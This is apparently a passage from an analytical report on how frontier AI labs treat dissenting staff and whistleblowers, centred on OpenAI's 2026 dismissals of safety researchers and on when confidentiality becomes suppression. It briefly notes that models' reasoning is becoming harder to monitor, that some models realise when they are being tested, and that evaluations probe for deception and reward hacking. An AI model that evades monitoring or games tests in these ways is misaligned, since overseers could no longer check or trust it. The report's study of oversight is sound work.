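On September 1, about a month before the dismissals, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and the concerns it had raised. Korbak had helped investigate why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. The letter says the article was about "supposed new, less monitorable architectures".

The three researchers say they were not the article's source and do not know who was. They also say they had no motive to leak, because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. That is plausible, since companies are unlikely to discuss unreleased designs with each other if the details may end up in the press. But someone who shared their worries might have thought publicity would put useful pressure on OpenAI, so the argument about motive is only weak evidence that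 they were not the source.

OpenAI has not publicly accused the three researchers of leaking to The Information. It is not known whether the article prompted the investigation, though the timing would fit. If it did, the three would have been obvious people to examine, whoever the source was, and investigators could have found an unapproved messaging app or an opened email that had nothing to do with the article. Dismissing someone over such a finding is not necessarily unfair, but a company will probably find some broken rules in any group it examines that closely.

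### Personal phones and disappearing messages

The Wall Street Journal published a longer investigation on October 22. According to EconoTimes's summary, OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their own phones. It discovered that some of them had been chatting on Signal with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, with disappearing messages switched on. OpenAI reportedly regarded Signal as an unapproved app, but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI's public statement had not mentioned Signal.

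The headline of Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) attributes the dismissals to the chats, which goes further than OpenAI's reported position. EconoTimes does not report which of the three had used disappearing messages or what the chats were about. Greenblatt has worked at Redwood, so some of the chats may have concerned the Hugging Face investigation, but they may equally have been private conversations among people in a small field.

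The chats nevertheless make OpenAI's case stronger than it first was. The company's published policy lists unauthorised use of alternative communication channels as misconduct, and a lab has good reasons for such a rule. It cannot check what staff have disclosed if their messages delete themselves, and after a hack of another company it may have to preserve records for a court or regulator. An employee who discussed the hack in disappearing messages could have caused problems for OpenAI even if every message was harmless.

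People who care about privacy also commonly use the setting, and security researchers tend to care about privacy more than most. Using it does not show that anyone leaked a secret. Losing the messages may even hurt the researchers, since Balesni says he never shared intellectual property and a full record could have supported him.

An at-will employee would find it hard to refuse the request to unlock personal phones, because the company could treat the refusal as a further breach of trust. A phone may contain messages to a spouse, a lawyer or a journalist. It is not publicly known what the security team searched for, how far back it looked, or whether it agreed to any limits.

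### Clear policies or unfinished rules

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies. They reply that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be right, because a lab can have a clear general rule against sharing restricted data but no settled rule about which data an evaluator may see during an emergency.

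Whether a message broke the rules would then depend on when it was sent. Suppose OpenAI decided on August 10 that a lawyer must approve every written answer to METR. A message that Korbak sent directly on August 3 would not have broken that rule, but the same message on August 12 would have. Someone reviewing his messages in September against the finished policy could easily count both as violations and begin to see a pattern.

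The letter also relies heavily on how people at OpenAI usually behaved. The three say they acted "within the working norms of the time" and that conduct considered normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. This is a weaker defence than saying they followed the written rules. If OpenAI's written policy banned Signal but many of its researchers used it with outside colleagues, the three could have acted normally and still broken the policy. They would have a fair complaint if OpenAI had enforced the ban only against them. OpenAI has not released records of how it treated other Signal users, which would show whether it had.

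### Three recommendations

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to share their letter widely among its staff, and they made three recommendations. They did not ask for their jobs back or for money.

The researchers' first request was that OpenAI keep its September promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. They wanted OpenAI to continue working with METR and not to use their dismissal as a reason to give evaluators less access or a narrower task.

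They also asked OpenAI to preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models. They argued that OpenAI and its competitors should not pursue developments that make a model's reasoning harder to read as long as labs rely on reading it to keep the model safe. They quoted public statements by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction".

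Finally, they asked the company to protect open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. They wanted it to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company. They also wanted it to set out how employees may work with external safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

OpenAI said it agreed with all this, but some of the recommendations would constrain it more than others. The second, taken literally, could require OpenAI to abandon a better-performing model design because people could not follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI could agree in general terms that monitorability matters without giving anything up, and its statement on X, at least as the press reported it, did not commit it to rejecting any particular design.

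OpenAI's agreement with the third recommendation is a little awkward. Clear policies should have made it easy to tell staff how they may deal with outside organisations, and if OpenAI agrees that staff need clearer rules, the researchers' claim of confusion becomes more believable. OpenAI could answer that its rules on sensitive information were clear and only its guidance on collaboration needed work. That would be reasonable for an opened email but less convincing for messages to METR.

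### What happens to evaluators' access

OpenAI said on October 9 that it remained committed to bringing in third-party evaluators. According to EconoTimes, as of October 23 it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and had promised more details in the coming weeks. This counts against the researchers' fear that the company would use their dismissal to end such work altogether, but it does not show whether METR would be among the assessors or how much the assessors would be allowed to see.

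Those contracts could prevent a repeat of the dispute if they specify which systems evaluators may enter and which questions staff may answer directly. An evaluator with truly employee-like access could look up much of what Korbak might have told METR, so an employee who told the evaluator the same things would disclose little. But access to records is less useful if staff are afraid to explain them. An evaluator might see the empty entry in the invented engineer's launch records but need one of the engineer's colleagues to explain that managers had skipped the test. If that colleague isn't sure whether he may answer, or which app he may use, he will probably refer the evaluator to a lawyer.

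### What OpenAI has not disclosed

As of late October, OpenAI had not publicly identified any document, message or date behind its findings, or said which violations it attributed to each person. It had not published the rules that governed contact with METR during the investigation. It is also not publicly known who decided to dismiss the researchers, or whether the oversight bodies that received the letter had reviewed the evidence beforehand.

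Some of this silence is understandable. As in 2024, OpenAI can hardly quote secrets in public, and detailed accusations might lead to a defamation suit. The three might also bring a claim over their dismissal. California's SB 53 might not help Korbak and Balesni, though, because it does not list evaluators among the people to whom staff can safely report a danger.

These reasons apply less strongly to a private explanation. The researchers already know what they sent to METR, to other companies and to Greenblatt, so OpenAI could tell them which messages it objected to without revealing anything new. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three with any specific concerns, but predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". A refusal would not prove him right, since employers, on legal advice, often avoid putting such reasons in writing. But a letter that named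 the messages and the rules at issue would let the three answer the charges.

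## How much dissent do these rules suppress?

If OpenAI's employees now keep quiet about safety, as the three dismissed researchers fear, people outside the company will probably not notice. They can count only the warnings that employees gave, and they can infer almost nothing from that count about how many were withheld.

Suppose lab employees issue ten public warnings in a year, and fear stops a share *s* of everyone who would otherwise have spoken. The number who would have spoken is then

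10 / (1 − *s*).

If ten staff members gave warnings in one year, the number who had concerns but stayed silent could be ten or 190, depending on whether 50% or 95% of concerned staff kept quiet. Twenty warnings the next year would not reveal the true share, because staff might have become braver or just more alarmed.

Some employees also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the rules. The engineer who found the missing test might say nothing because she decides the old score is good enough, or because her manager promises to run the test next week. Rules suppress her dissent only if she would have spoken without them. Suppose 100 employees have a concern and 20 voice it. If ten more would have spoken under gentler rules, the current rules have silenced those ten, not all 80 who stayed quiet.

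### Asking the staff

One way around the problem is to survey employees anonymously. AIWI developed such a survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved the questions. Any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or Microsoft's AI division can take part. The questions cover whether employees know of concerns that people could raise, what stops people from raising them, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels are available. AIWI has promised a report but does not appear to have published one.

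The design of AIWI's survey shows how hard suppressed dissent is to measure. To check that anonymous respondents work at a lab, AIWI recruits through particular routes, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and removes contradictory responses. It promises to collect no metadata, yet says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. That may mean something harmless, such as the time they take, but the contradiction might put off nervous employees, whom AIWI most needs to hear from. People with a grievance may be keener than average to respond. These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody can tell from the responses which is larger.

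Respondents do not have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. This protects respondents, but comparing labs with strict and relaxed rules would be one of the better ways to find out what effect the rules have.

The group has also interviewed current and former insiders, and reported in 2025 that many employees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One insider felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected subtle consequences for using it, rather than dismissal. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower support group are probably less trusting than their colleagues, so these interviews are better evidence of what employees worry about than of how common those worries are.

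A survey by a firm called Movchan Agency produced a more dramatic figure. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% named fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% named fear of losing equity or vesting.

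The 82% figure shouldn't be applied to frontier labs, because "AI workers" could be employees of any of thousands of companies, and the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety. Someone who once stayed silent while a colleague exaggerated in a product demonstration would count. The figure's reliability also depends on how the agency found its respondents, since a survey about silence may attract people who have kept quiet about a concern.

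A confidentiality agreement does not usually stop anyone from speaking in an internal meeting, so it is unlikely to explain why people stayed quiet there. If the 40% refers to the people who stayed quiet, then about a third of all respondents (0.82 × 0.40 ≈ 33%) did so at least partly to protect their equity. Research described by the University of Manchester also points to the workplace rather than the contract, because it found that AI engineers recognise ethical risks but workplace culture keeps them from acting. This research is part of a doctoral project, is not specific to frontier labs, and still needs the larger survey that the researchers plan.

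### Talking to an outside reviewer

Employees may also censor themselves during third-party compliance reviews, in which an outside party checks whether a lab follows its safety framework. Homewood and colleagues list this among the practical obstacles to such reviews but do not measure it. However, they also cite earlier work in which employees told reviewers about problems they had not shared with upper management.

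Which effect is stronger probably depends on how the company arranges the interviews. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a lab could protect its secrets by tracking which files reviewers read and escorting them around the building, and they note that lawyers may need to oversee what the lab hands over. Those precautions are sensible for documents, but if a company lawyer also sat in on the interview, the engineer would be unlikely to volunteer that her managers had reused an old score. She might mention it to a reviewer who met her alone and reported findings without names. At OpenAI, she would now also have Tomek Korbak's dismissal to think about, whatever the company's real reasons for it.

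### The safety executive who opposed a launch

OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 is one of the cases critics cite most often. Sayidali and colleagues write that it came within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The product was ChatGPT's planned erotica feature. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denies the accusation.

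The timing of her dismissal fits retaliation, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because objecting to risky launches is a large part of a safety executive's job. If she raised a serious objection every month or so, her dismissal would have come within weeks of one whatever the reason for it. It would help more to know when the discrimination complaint arose and who made it, but those details aren't public. OpenAI's account would be easier to believe if a colleague had complained before she opposed the feature, and hers would be easier to believe if managers went looking for complaints afterwards.

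Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for whistleblower protection, argue that almost nobody could prove that such a firing was retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to the remaining staff. Their point holds even if OpenAI told the truth. The company could hardly publish a personnel file to reassure its employees, since the file also concerned the man who had allegedly suffered the discrimination. Colleagues who cannot tell what happened may decide that opposing a launch is not worth the risk.

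There is no direct evidence of how many reached that conclusion. Open dissent at OpenAI continued through 2026, so the firing did not silence the staff as a whole. It may have had more effect on other executives and policy staff, who are easier to replace than a leading researcher.

### Thirty whistleblowers in other industries

Past cases give firmer figures for what happens to people who speak out. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work, and gave a range where facts were missing.

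Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20–30% lost their jobs unjustly. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% and helped those of 17–30%.

These rates could be much higher than the rate for whistleblowers in general. Beri and Baker say that their sample includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower got a report through, and retaliation helps to make a case famous. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 100 of them suffer retaliation. If 15% of those 100 become well known, compared with 1% of the other 900, lists of famous cases will contain 15 people who suffered retaliation and nine who did not. A researcher who sampled from those lists would find a retaliation rate of about 63%, when the true rate was 10%. An employee therefore can't use the study to forecast her own chances of retaliation. Even as an estimate for famous cases, the 57% figure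 comes from only 30 people and has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

The study is more useful on what deters whistleblowers. The researchers tried to record which deterrents each whistleblower had faced, but often could not tell. Where they could tell, 13 of 18 whistleblowers feared retaliation, 12 of 17 doubted that anyone would act on their report, and 14 of 21 stood to lose social standing. The three deterrents were about equally common in these cases, although Ganz and Koch call doubt about action the primary one.

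Fear of legal consequences was present in only five of the study's 17 cases. The study probably understates this fear, and perhaps the other deterrents too, because everyone in it eventually spoke. It would have missed anyone whom a confidentiality agreement had frightened into permanent silence. The low count is therefore weak evidence that contracts and secrecy laws matter less than jobs and colleagues.

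These findings are hard to apply to AI labs. Government bodies account for 43% of the cases, and the most common kinds of wrongdoing were fraud and safety violations, whereas an AI researcher may be worried about something legal. Beri and Baker think the social consequences of speaking out could be serious in AI because the industry is so tight-knit. The damage to careers might be smaller, at least for researchers, because rival labs compete to hire them. Pavel Izmailov, for example, found jobs at two rival labs after OpenAI fired him.

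AIWI has published case studies of six named whistleblowers from AI and large technology companies. Three of them went on to found organisations that work on AI accountability. But whistleblowers can fare badly even when they win in court. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won both of his legal cases and received about £10,000, but he is still unemployed.

Beri and Baker recommend financial rewards, along with legal protection and anonymous reporting. The hope of money was a factor in 27% of their cases, although only four of the 30 people used an official process that could have rewarded them. They also cite a review of experiments that found rewards make people more likely to report. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties resulting from their tips. Beri and Baker suggest that an AI programme might need to pay more because lab staff have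 so much to lose.

The case for rewards is reasonable, but it depends on large penalties. For an engineer who earns $557,000 a year, a 30% share of the penalty would replace one year's pay only if the penalty were at least about $1.9 million. If she reports a dangerous launch that broke no law, there will be no penalty and so no reward.

### A lifetime ban on criticism

*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a November 2026 Washington Post report about a sweeping non-disparagement agreement at Google DeepMind in London. Many staff signed it as a condition of employment. Dozens discussed it internally, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. It is unclear whether Google would or could enforce it. One employee told the Post that even if the agreement was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

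Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers want it to change the old agreements too. Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (2026) gives Sofia Liguori some of the credit for Google's reversal on former staff. Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, objected to Google and Amazon's $1.2 billion cloud contract with Israel.

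This is fairly direct evidence of suppression, because workers identified a rule and said it kept them from informing the public. The employees Wilkins quotes also spoke anonymously. But dozens of their colleagues discussed the clause among themselves, a named engineer campaigned publicly, and Google made some concessions. The clause seems to have made criticism more frightening without preventing it. Google has told outside assessors that its agreements cannot block safety reports, so the clause may matter most for criticism on other subjects, such as military work, and for employees who do not know about the exception.

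### Researchers the labs cannot easily replace

Some lab employees criticise their companies under their own names and keep their jobs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers who speak out online and have repeatedly clashed with company strategy. More than 1,000 employees of frontier labs backed a petition known as "pacing the frontier". After some researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it, including bills in Illinois and California. An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said that what the company saw in its own technology ultimately drove its positions.

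These episodes are hard to reconcile with the idea that labs have frightened their whole staff into silence. But Curi also explains that the most prominent critics can take risks that others cannot, because very few people can do their work and competition for them has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab that dismissed such a researcher might lose her to a competitor. A lawyer, a recruiter or a contractor who labels training data has no such protection. In 2025, more than 30 current and former xAI workers who did this kind of labelling reported that the company's Grok model had produced sexual abuse images of children. AIWI includes their reports among its anonymous cases.

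Signing a petition is also safer than most other kinds of dissent. If a lab would dismiss at most three signatories, everyone who signed a three-person letter could lose their job, but each of 300 signatories would face a risk of only 1%. The petition's size is therefore good evidence that staff felt free to sign it, but much weaker evidence that any one of them would feel free to object alone.

### Coxon's resignation

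Jacob Coxon spoke alone, at least at first. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. On September 8, 2026, he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post (paddo, 2026), put the thread at 169 million views five days later.

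Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo, though he also published a plan to keep building.

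All this is strong evidence that Anthropic does not suppress talk of catastrophe. It is weaker evidence about how the company treats unwelcome opinions, because employees risk little by voicing a view that their chief executive largely shares.

Coxon presumably had a confidentiality agreement with each of the two companies. The agreements are not public, but he did not need to break them to say what he said. In his interview with Axios he talked about the pressure to race, what he called "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, and models that realise when someone is testing them, which was already known from published evaluations. He did not describe an unreleased model, a training method or a skipped test. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, though he worried that it would have to cut corners later. He therefore had no hidden violation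 to expose, and his case cannot show what would happen to someone who did.

He was unusual in other ways too. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) notes that he was leaving the AI industry, so he had little reason to fear being blacklisted, the most common worry in the Movchan survey. He had also left before any of his Anthropic equity vested.

Reuters reported that Congress responded more broadly than it had to earlier warnings from lab staff. Dozens of members, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists their proposals, which ranged from a select committee on AI to a mandatory "kill switch" and a pause in the development of advanced AI. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, gave no sign that they considered the matter urgent. One senior Democrat said anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that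 people who made extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility.

A sceptic like that cannot check a general warning. In the same week, Senator Blumenthal could question OpenAI about specific failures because the company had let outside evaluators examine its records of the Hugging Face hack. His letter reached far fewer people than Coxon's posts, but it was much harder to answer with a statement of shared concern.

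### Free opinions and secret facts

The labs' rules probably suppress little general criticism by sought-after researchers, but considerably more disclosure of specific facts. An employee at Anthropic or OpenAI can usually say in public that AI might kill everyone, but she isn't allowed to say which test her managers skipped. The evidence of open dissent and the evidence of fear may both be sound, because they mostly concern different kinds of speech. The judgment about general criticism rests on public statements, while the one about specific facts is partly an inference from the contracts and from how leak investigations work, since nobody can count the facts that stayed secret.

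Employees are safer voicing an opinion that many colleagues share than disclosing a secret that few know. A thousand employees can believe that their lab is moving too fast, but perhaps only a handful know about a skipped test. Disclosing a fact is also easier to punish, because the company can point to a confidentiality agreement that forbids it. Dismissing someone for a widely held opinion would be embarrassing and might anger the colleagues who share it.

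Some specific facts get out anyway. Between March 2025 and February 2026, AIWI found 16 cases in which insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists. OpenAI accounted for six and xAI for five. In April 2025, for example, insiders who would not be named told a reporter that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluation of its flagship models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions rather than the ones it released. That is close to what the engineer in the invented case discovered.

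AIWI says that anonymous reporting now far outpaces public disclosure, but its numbers cannot establish a trend. It chose its 22 published cases from more than 70, the six named ones go back many years, and it made its count before Coxon and his colleagues spoke out. The anonymous cases show that the rules fail to keep every embarrassing fact secret, but there is no way to tell from them how many other employees considered calling a reporter and decided against it.

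Other facts may be reaching the authorities without the public knowing. A count of dissenters based on news stories would miss anyone who reports only to California's Attorney General or the EU's AI Office.

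## Where does legitimate information security end and suppression begin?

AI labs should keep some information secret, such as how to copy a model or get past its safeguards. People who agree on that still disagree about who should hear the other information labs keep secret. Some would limit employees to internal channels. Others would let them go to regulators, directors and vetted evaluators, but not to the press. Still others would allow public disclosure as a last resort.

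### Who should hear a warning

The argument for using only internal channels starts from the premise that a secret becomes harder to control with each person who learns it, and that nobody can take it back. It also assumes that outsiders rarely know a system well enough to judge a concern about it. If managers can also fix a real fault fastest, a report to an outsider adds danger and very little safety. No frontier lab defends this position in full, since the law already protects some reports to the authorities. But Meta forbids leaks whatever the motive, and OpenAI's policy makes a similar point about context.

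The obvious problem is that managers may have caused the fault. In the invented case, they decided to skip the test, and an internal report about it could easily come back to them. A defender could answer that staff can report to the board instead, and that a company that ignores real dangers will eventually face lawsuits and lose customers. That answer is fair for faults that customers will notice, but weak for a catastrophe, when compensation would come too late, or for a skipped test that nobody outside the company ever hears about.

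People who favour sharing secrets with vetted recipients agree that secrets can be dangerous in the wrong hands, but they do not accept that every outsider is a danger. A regulator or an evaluator can accept a duty of confidentiality, hire people who understand the system, and judge a launch without profiting from it. Supporters also doubt that labs check themselves well enough. Brundage et al. (2026) find that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or corporate accounts.

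Most American legislation on the subject, including SB 53 and Senator Grassley's bill, reflects this view, as does some research on treaties. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for states to check that their rivals are obeying an agreement. One is a whistleblower programme, which Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect to be narrow in scope and closed to the public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) also relies on whistleblowers and interviews to expose banned research.

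Vetted recipients may be unable or unwilling to act, though. A regulator may have no power over a launch that breaks no law, and an evaluator that works at a lab's invitation may not want to risk losing that invitation. The best long-term answer is probably to strengthen the recipients, for instance by letting a regulator delay a launch, which no newspaper can do. But this doesn't help an employee who has a concern before that change is made.

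The case for public disclosure starts from that gap. Its premises are that a closed group of recipients can all fail at once, that the public bears much of the risk, and that publicity can make officials act when a private report has not. The right-to-warn signatories and Gitau and colleagues hold this position, and EU and British law accept it under certain conditions.

An example from airline security supports the premise about publicity. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a US air marshal, learned that his agency was cancelling overnight missions to save on hotels, shortly after it had warned marshals of a possible hijacking plot. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), he asked a supervisor about it and then called the inspector general's office, where an agent told him nothing could be done. He then told a reporter, members of Congress protested,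 and the agency reversed the decision within a day. The agency fired him in 2006, but the court ruled that federal whistleblower law could cover his disclosure because no statute specifically prohibited it.

The agency also had a serious argument, because potential hijackers could read the story too and MacLean could not know that the marshals would be back so quickly. An employee who goes public risks other people's safety and decides for herself when the other channels have failed. The EU takes part of that decision away from employees by giving authorities a deadline to respond. The deadline does not remove the risk, but it stops employees from going public on the first day.

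### Five questions to ask about a rule

These positions are hard to apply to a whole company, because a confidentiality rule that is right for model weights may be wrong for information about a missed test. Judging one rule at a time is easier.

Whether secrecy is legitimate depends first on how much harm disclosure would do, and to whom. Stolen model weights could endanger almost everyone, whereas news of a skipped safety test mostly costs the lab money. A lab may still protect its ordinary business secrets, but the risk of losing money cannot justify much silence about danger.

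The harm depends on who receives the information. The engineer's launch records may describe how the model broke into a test network, so posting them online could help attackers. Showing them to an official in confidence is much less risky, though somebody could still hack the official. A rule that forbids both blocks a useful report while adding very little security.

It also matters whether a warning would still be clear with less detail. The engineer can leave the launch records out of hers. If a warning makes no sense without details of a secret training method, it would be better to show the method to two experts than to describe it vaguely to everyone.

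A ban on taking concerns outside the lab is easier to defend if employees have an internal route that works. A hotline works only if someone with the power to act reads each report and answers within a reasonable time. If the report is about a launch, that person cannot be the one who approved it. Labs do not publish what their hotlines achieve, so employees mostly have to guess whether reporting will make a difference.

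Last, staff need to know the rule beforehand. MacLean's agency sent its message to marshals' phones without marking it as sensitive, and formally classified it only after firing him. Because nobody could have known about the rule at the time, it did not protect anything then, even if it later helped the agency punish him.

Some of these questions matter more than others. A lab would be right to ban publishing instructions for a biological weapon even if its hotline for reporting concerns were useless, because the harm would be so large and anyone could warn of the danger without including the instructions.

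### Model weights and criticism

A ban on sharing weights looks legitimate on every question. The harm from a leak could be enormous and permanent. A lab can still satisfy a government tester by letting her examine the model on the company's machines. An employee can describe a danger without sharing the weights, and the ban leaves every other channel open to her. Because weights are files, she is unlikely to break the rule by misunderstanding it.

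A ban on criticism, like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements, does badly on nearly all of them. It mainly protects the company's reputation, which a justified warning will often harm. OpenAI's version applied to statements made to anyone. Even a one-line opinion that leaves out all the facts breaks the ban. The person bound by it has usually left the company, and managers there now have little reason to listen to her. Whether a remark is "disparaging" depends partly on who is reading it, so she can't be sure in advance what she may say.

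A company could reply that adults are free to sell their silence for a fair price, which is reasonable in a private quarrel over, say, a bad manager. But when the silence concerns a dangerous product, the people who most need the warning never agreed to the deal. A narrower clause would be much easier to defend if it only stopped former colleagues from insulting one another, made an exception for safety concerns, and was not kept secret.

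Most confidentiality rules fall somewhere between these two, and so do the cases that cause trouble.

### A safety document sent out for comment

Suppose an employee writes a paper on how her lab should prepare for AGI, removes the technical secrets, and sends it to three outside experts, as Leopold Aschenbrenner says he did at OpenAI. This would probably do little harm. Sharing the paper with three known readers is less risky than making it public, though the risk is greater if none of them has promised to keep it private. If one sentence reveals a company plan, she could cut it, unless that is the sentence she wants advice about. She could also easily ask a manager before sending the paper.

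A lab can therefore reasonably require approval before such a document goes out. Refusing every request would be much harder to defend, because outside experts might notice a gap that everyone inside no longer sees. If colleagues routinely skip the approval and nobody objects, new staff will assume this is allowed. A warning seems about right for a first breach of this kind. Dismissal would require something worse, such as lying to the investigators.

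OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of not being forthcoming about who had received his document. In *OpenAI #8*, a blog commentary on the dispute, Mowshowitz replies that the company could easily look up the recipients because it was a Google document. That makes Aschenbrenner's forgetting less suspicious, since he would have gained almost nothing by lying. Mowshowitz also argues that the document must have been the worst thing OpenAI found, because a team had gone through all his communications. This is plausible, but an employer might also choose the breach that is easiest to prove.

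### An evaluator who hears too much

The next case arises when an employee tells an evaluator something that its contract does not cover. It may soon become common. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first outside organisations whose staff would work inside the company. (METR's inclusion partly answers the researchers dismissed in October, who had feared that OpenAI would stop working with it.)

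Each assessor has a limited task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which Transluce staff will work on site and review OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. These test for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

Suppose the engineer's lab has a similar arrangement and she tells the assessor about the missing test. A test of whether a model can break into networks is not an alignment evaluation, so she has gone beyond the contract. But the assessor presumably has a duty of confidentiality, and no attacker learns anything. She could have revealed less by telling the assessor which entry in the records to ask for. It would be better still for the assessor to request a wider scope, if the contract allows it. The breach is minor on these facts,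 but it would have been serious if she had described an unreleased training method because the assessor seemed curious.

The narrower the contract, the more often this will happen. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider the programme far more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, although he calls the partners credible and gives OpenAI credit for acting voluntarily. An assessor with employee-level access might find the empty entry without the engineer's help, so the engineer would not have to risk anything.

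OpenAI's protocols have sections on scope, discussions with employees and resolving disputes, and OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes confidentiality and publication terms for outside testers. Publishing such terms helps employees as well as testers because both can check the limits before they speak. Korbak and colleagues say the limits were still changing during the Hugging Face investigation.

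### A report that a new model is harder to monitor

An employee who tells a reporter that her lab's new model is harder to monitor may be disclosing how the lab built the model as well as the fact that people can no longer read its reasoning as well as before. The Information's article on OpenAI's Astra model included both kinds of information.

The public needs to know only that the lab's models have become harder to monitor. Revealing the technique responsible could itself reduce safety, because rivals who learn that it works may copy it and make their own models harder to monitor. So a lab can legitimately forbid staff to reveal the technique, and an employee who wants to raise the alarm has good reason to leave it out.

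A permanent ban on revealing the loss of monitoring would be much harder to justify. Governments and customers rely on a lab's safety checks, and they cannot respond if they do not know that one has been weakened. But going to a reporter would be premature if the employee had taken the problem to the board's safety committee a week earlier and it was still considering what to do. Her case would be fairly strong if the committee had dismissed the problem and the launch was the next day. A lab could avoid most of these conflicts by publishing, with each launch, a measure of how readable the model's reasoning is.

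### A security flaw the company will not fix

Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw helps attackers immediately, so it looks like the clearest case for silence. But attackers can also find the flaw themselves. Suppose they have a 2% chance of doing so each month. Over two years, the chance that they find it is

1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 38%.

If publishing the full details of a flaw would force a quick fix but give attackers a 30% chance of striking first, it would be slightly safer than two years of silence. It would be much more dangerous than three months of silence, during which the chance of an attack is about 6%. Announcing that the product has a serious flaw, without saying where, might put as much pressure on the company and help attackers much less.

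Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, works on roughly this principle. It normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2025 it has also publicly named the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw.

OpenAI seems to accept part of this for outsiders. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. An assessor can therefore expect to publish eventually, while an employee who found the same flaw might have to keep quiet indefinitely. Attackers would learn the same thing from either disclosure, so security alone does not explain the difference. A lab could fairly insist that employees try a regulator or the US government's cybersecurity agency first, and that they never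 publish instructions for exploiting a flaw. It would be less fair to forbid them to say that a flaw exists if the lab has not fixed it after months.

### Signs of selective enforcement

A company can write a sound rule and still enforce it mainly against people it wants to get rid of. Outsiders first notice the timing, such as when a firing comes soon after an employee raises a safety concern. But timing proves little at a company where staff argue about safety all the time, because almost any firing there would follow a disagreement.

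Unclear rules, unequal treatment, shifting reasons and a lack of written reasons are harder to see from outside. The table shows what is publicly known about each.

| Sign | April 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious timing | Months after Aschenbrenner's warning over his memo to the board, but also, he says, after a promotion | Less than three weeks after Altman promised evaluators more access, and a month after the Astra article |
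| Unclear rules | He says colleagues commonly asked outsiders for comments; any written policy is not public | OpenAI says its policies were clear; the researchers say those for the Hugging Face investigation were unfinished |
| Unequal treatment | Unknown | Unknown |
| Shifting reasons | The public reason, a leak, has not changed; he says he heard others in private | The public reason, mishandled information, has not changed; the three say they heard different ones |
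| No written reasons | None public; unclear whether either man received any | Korbak says he received none; unclear for Wang and Balesni |

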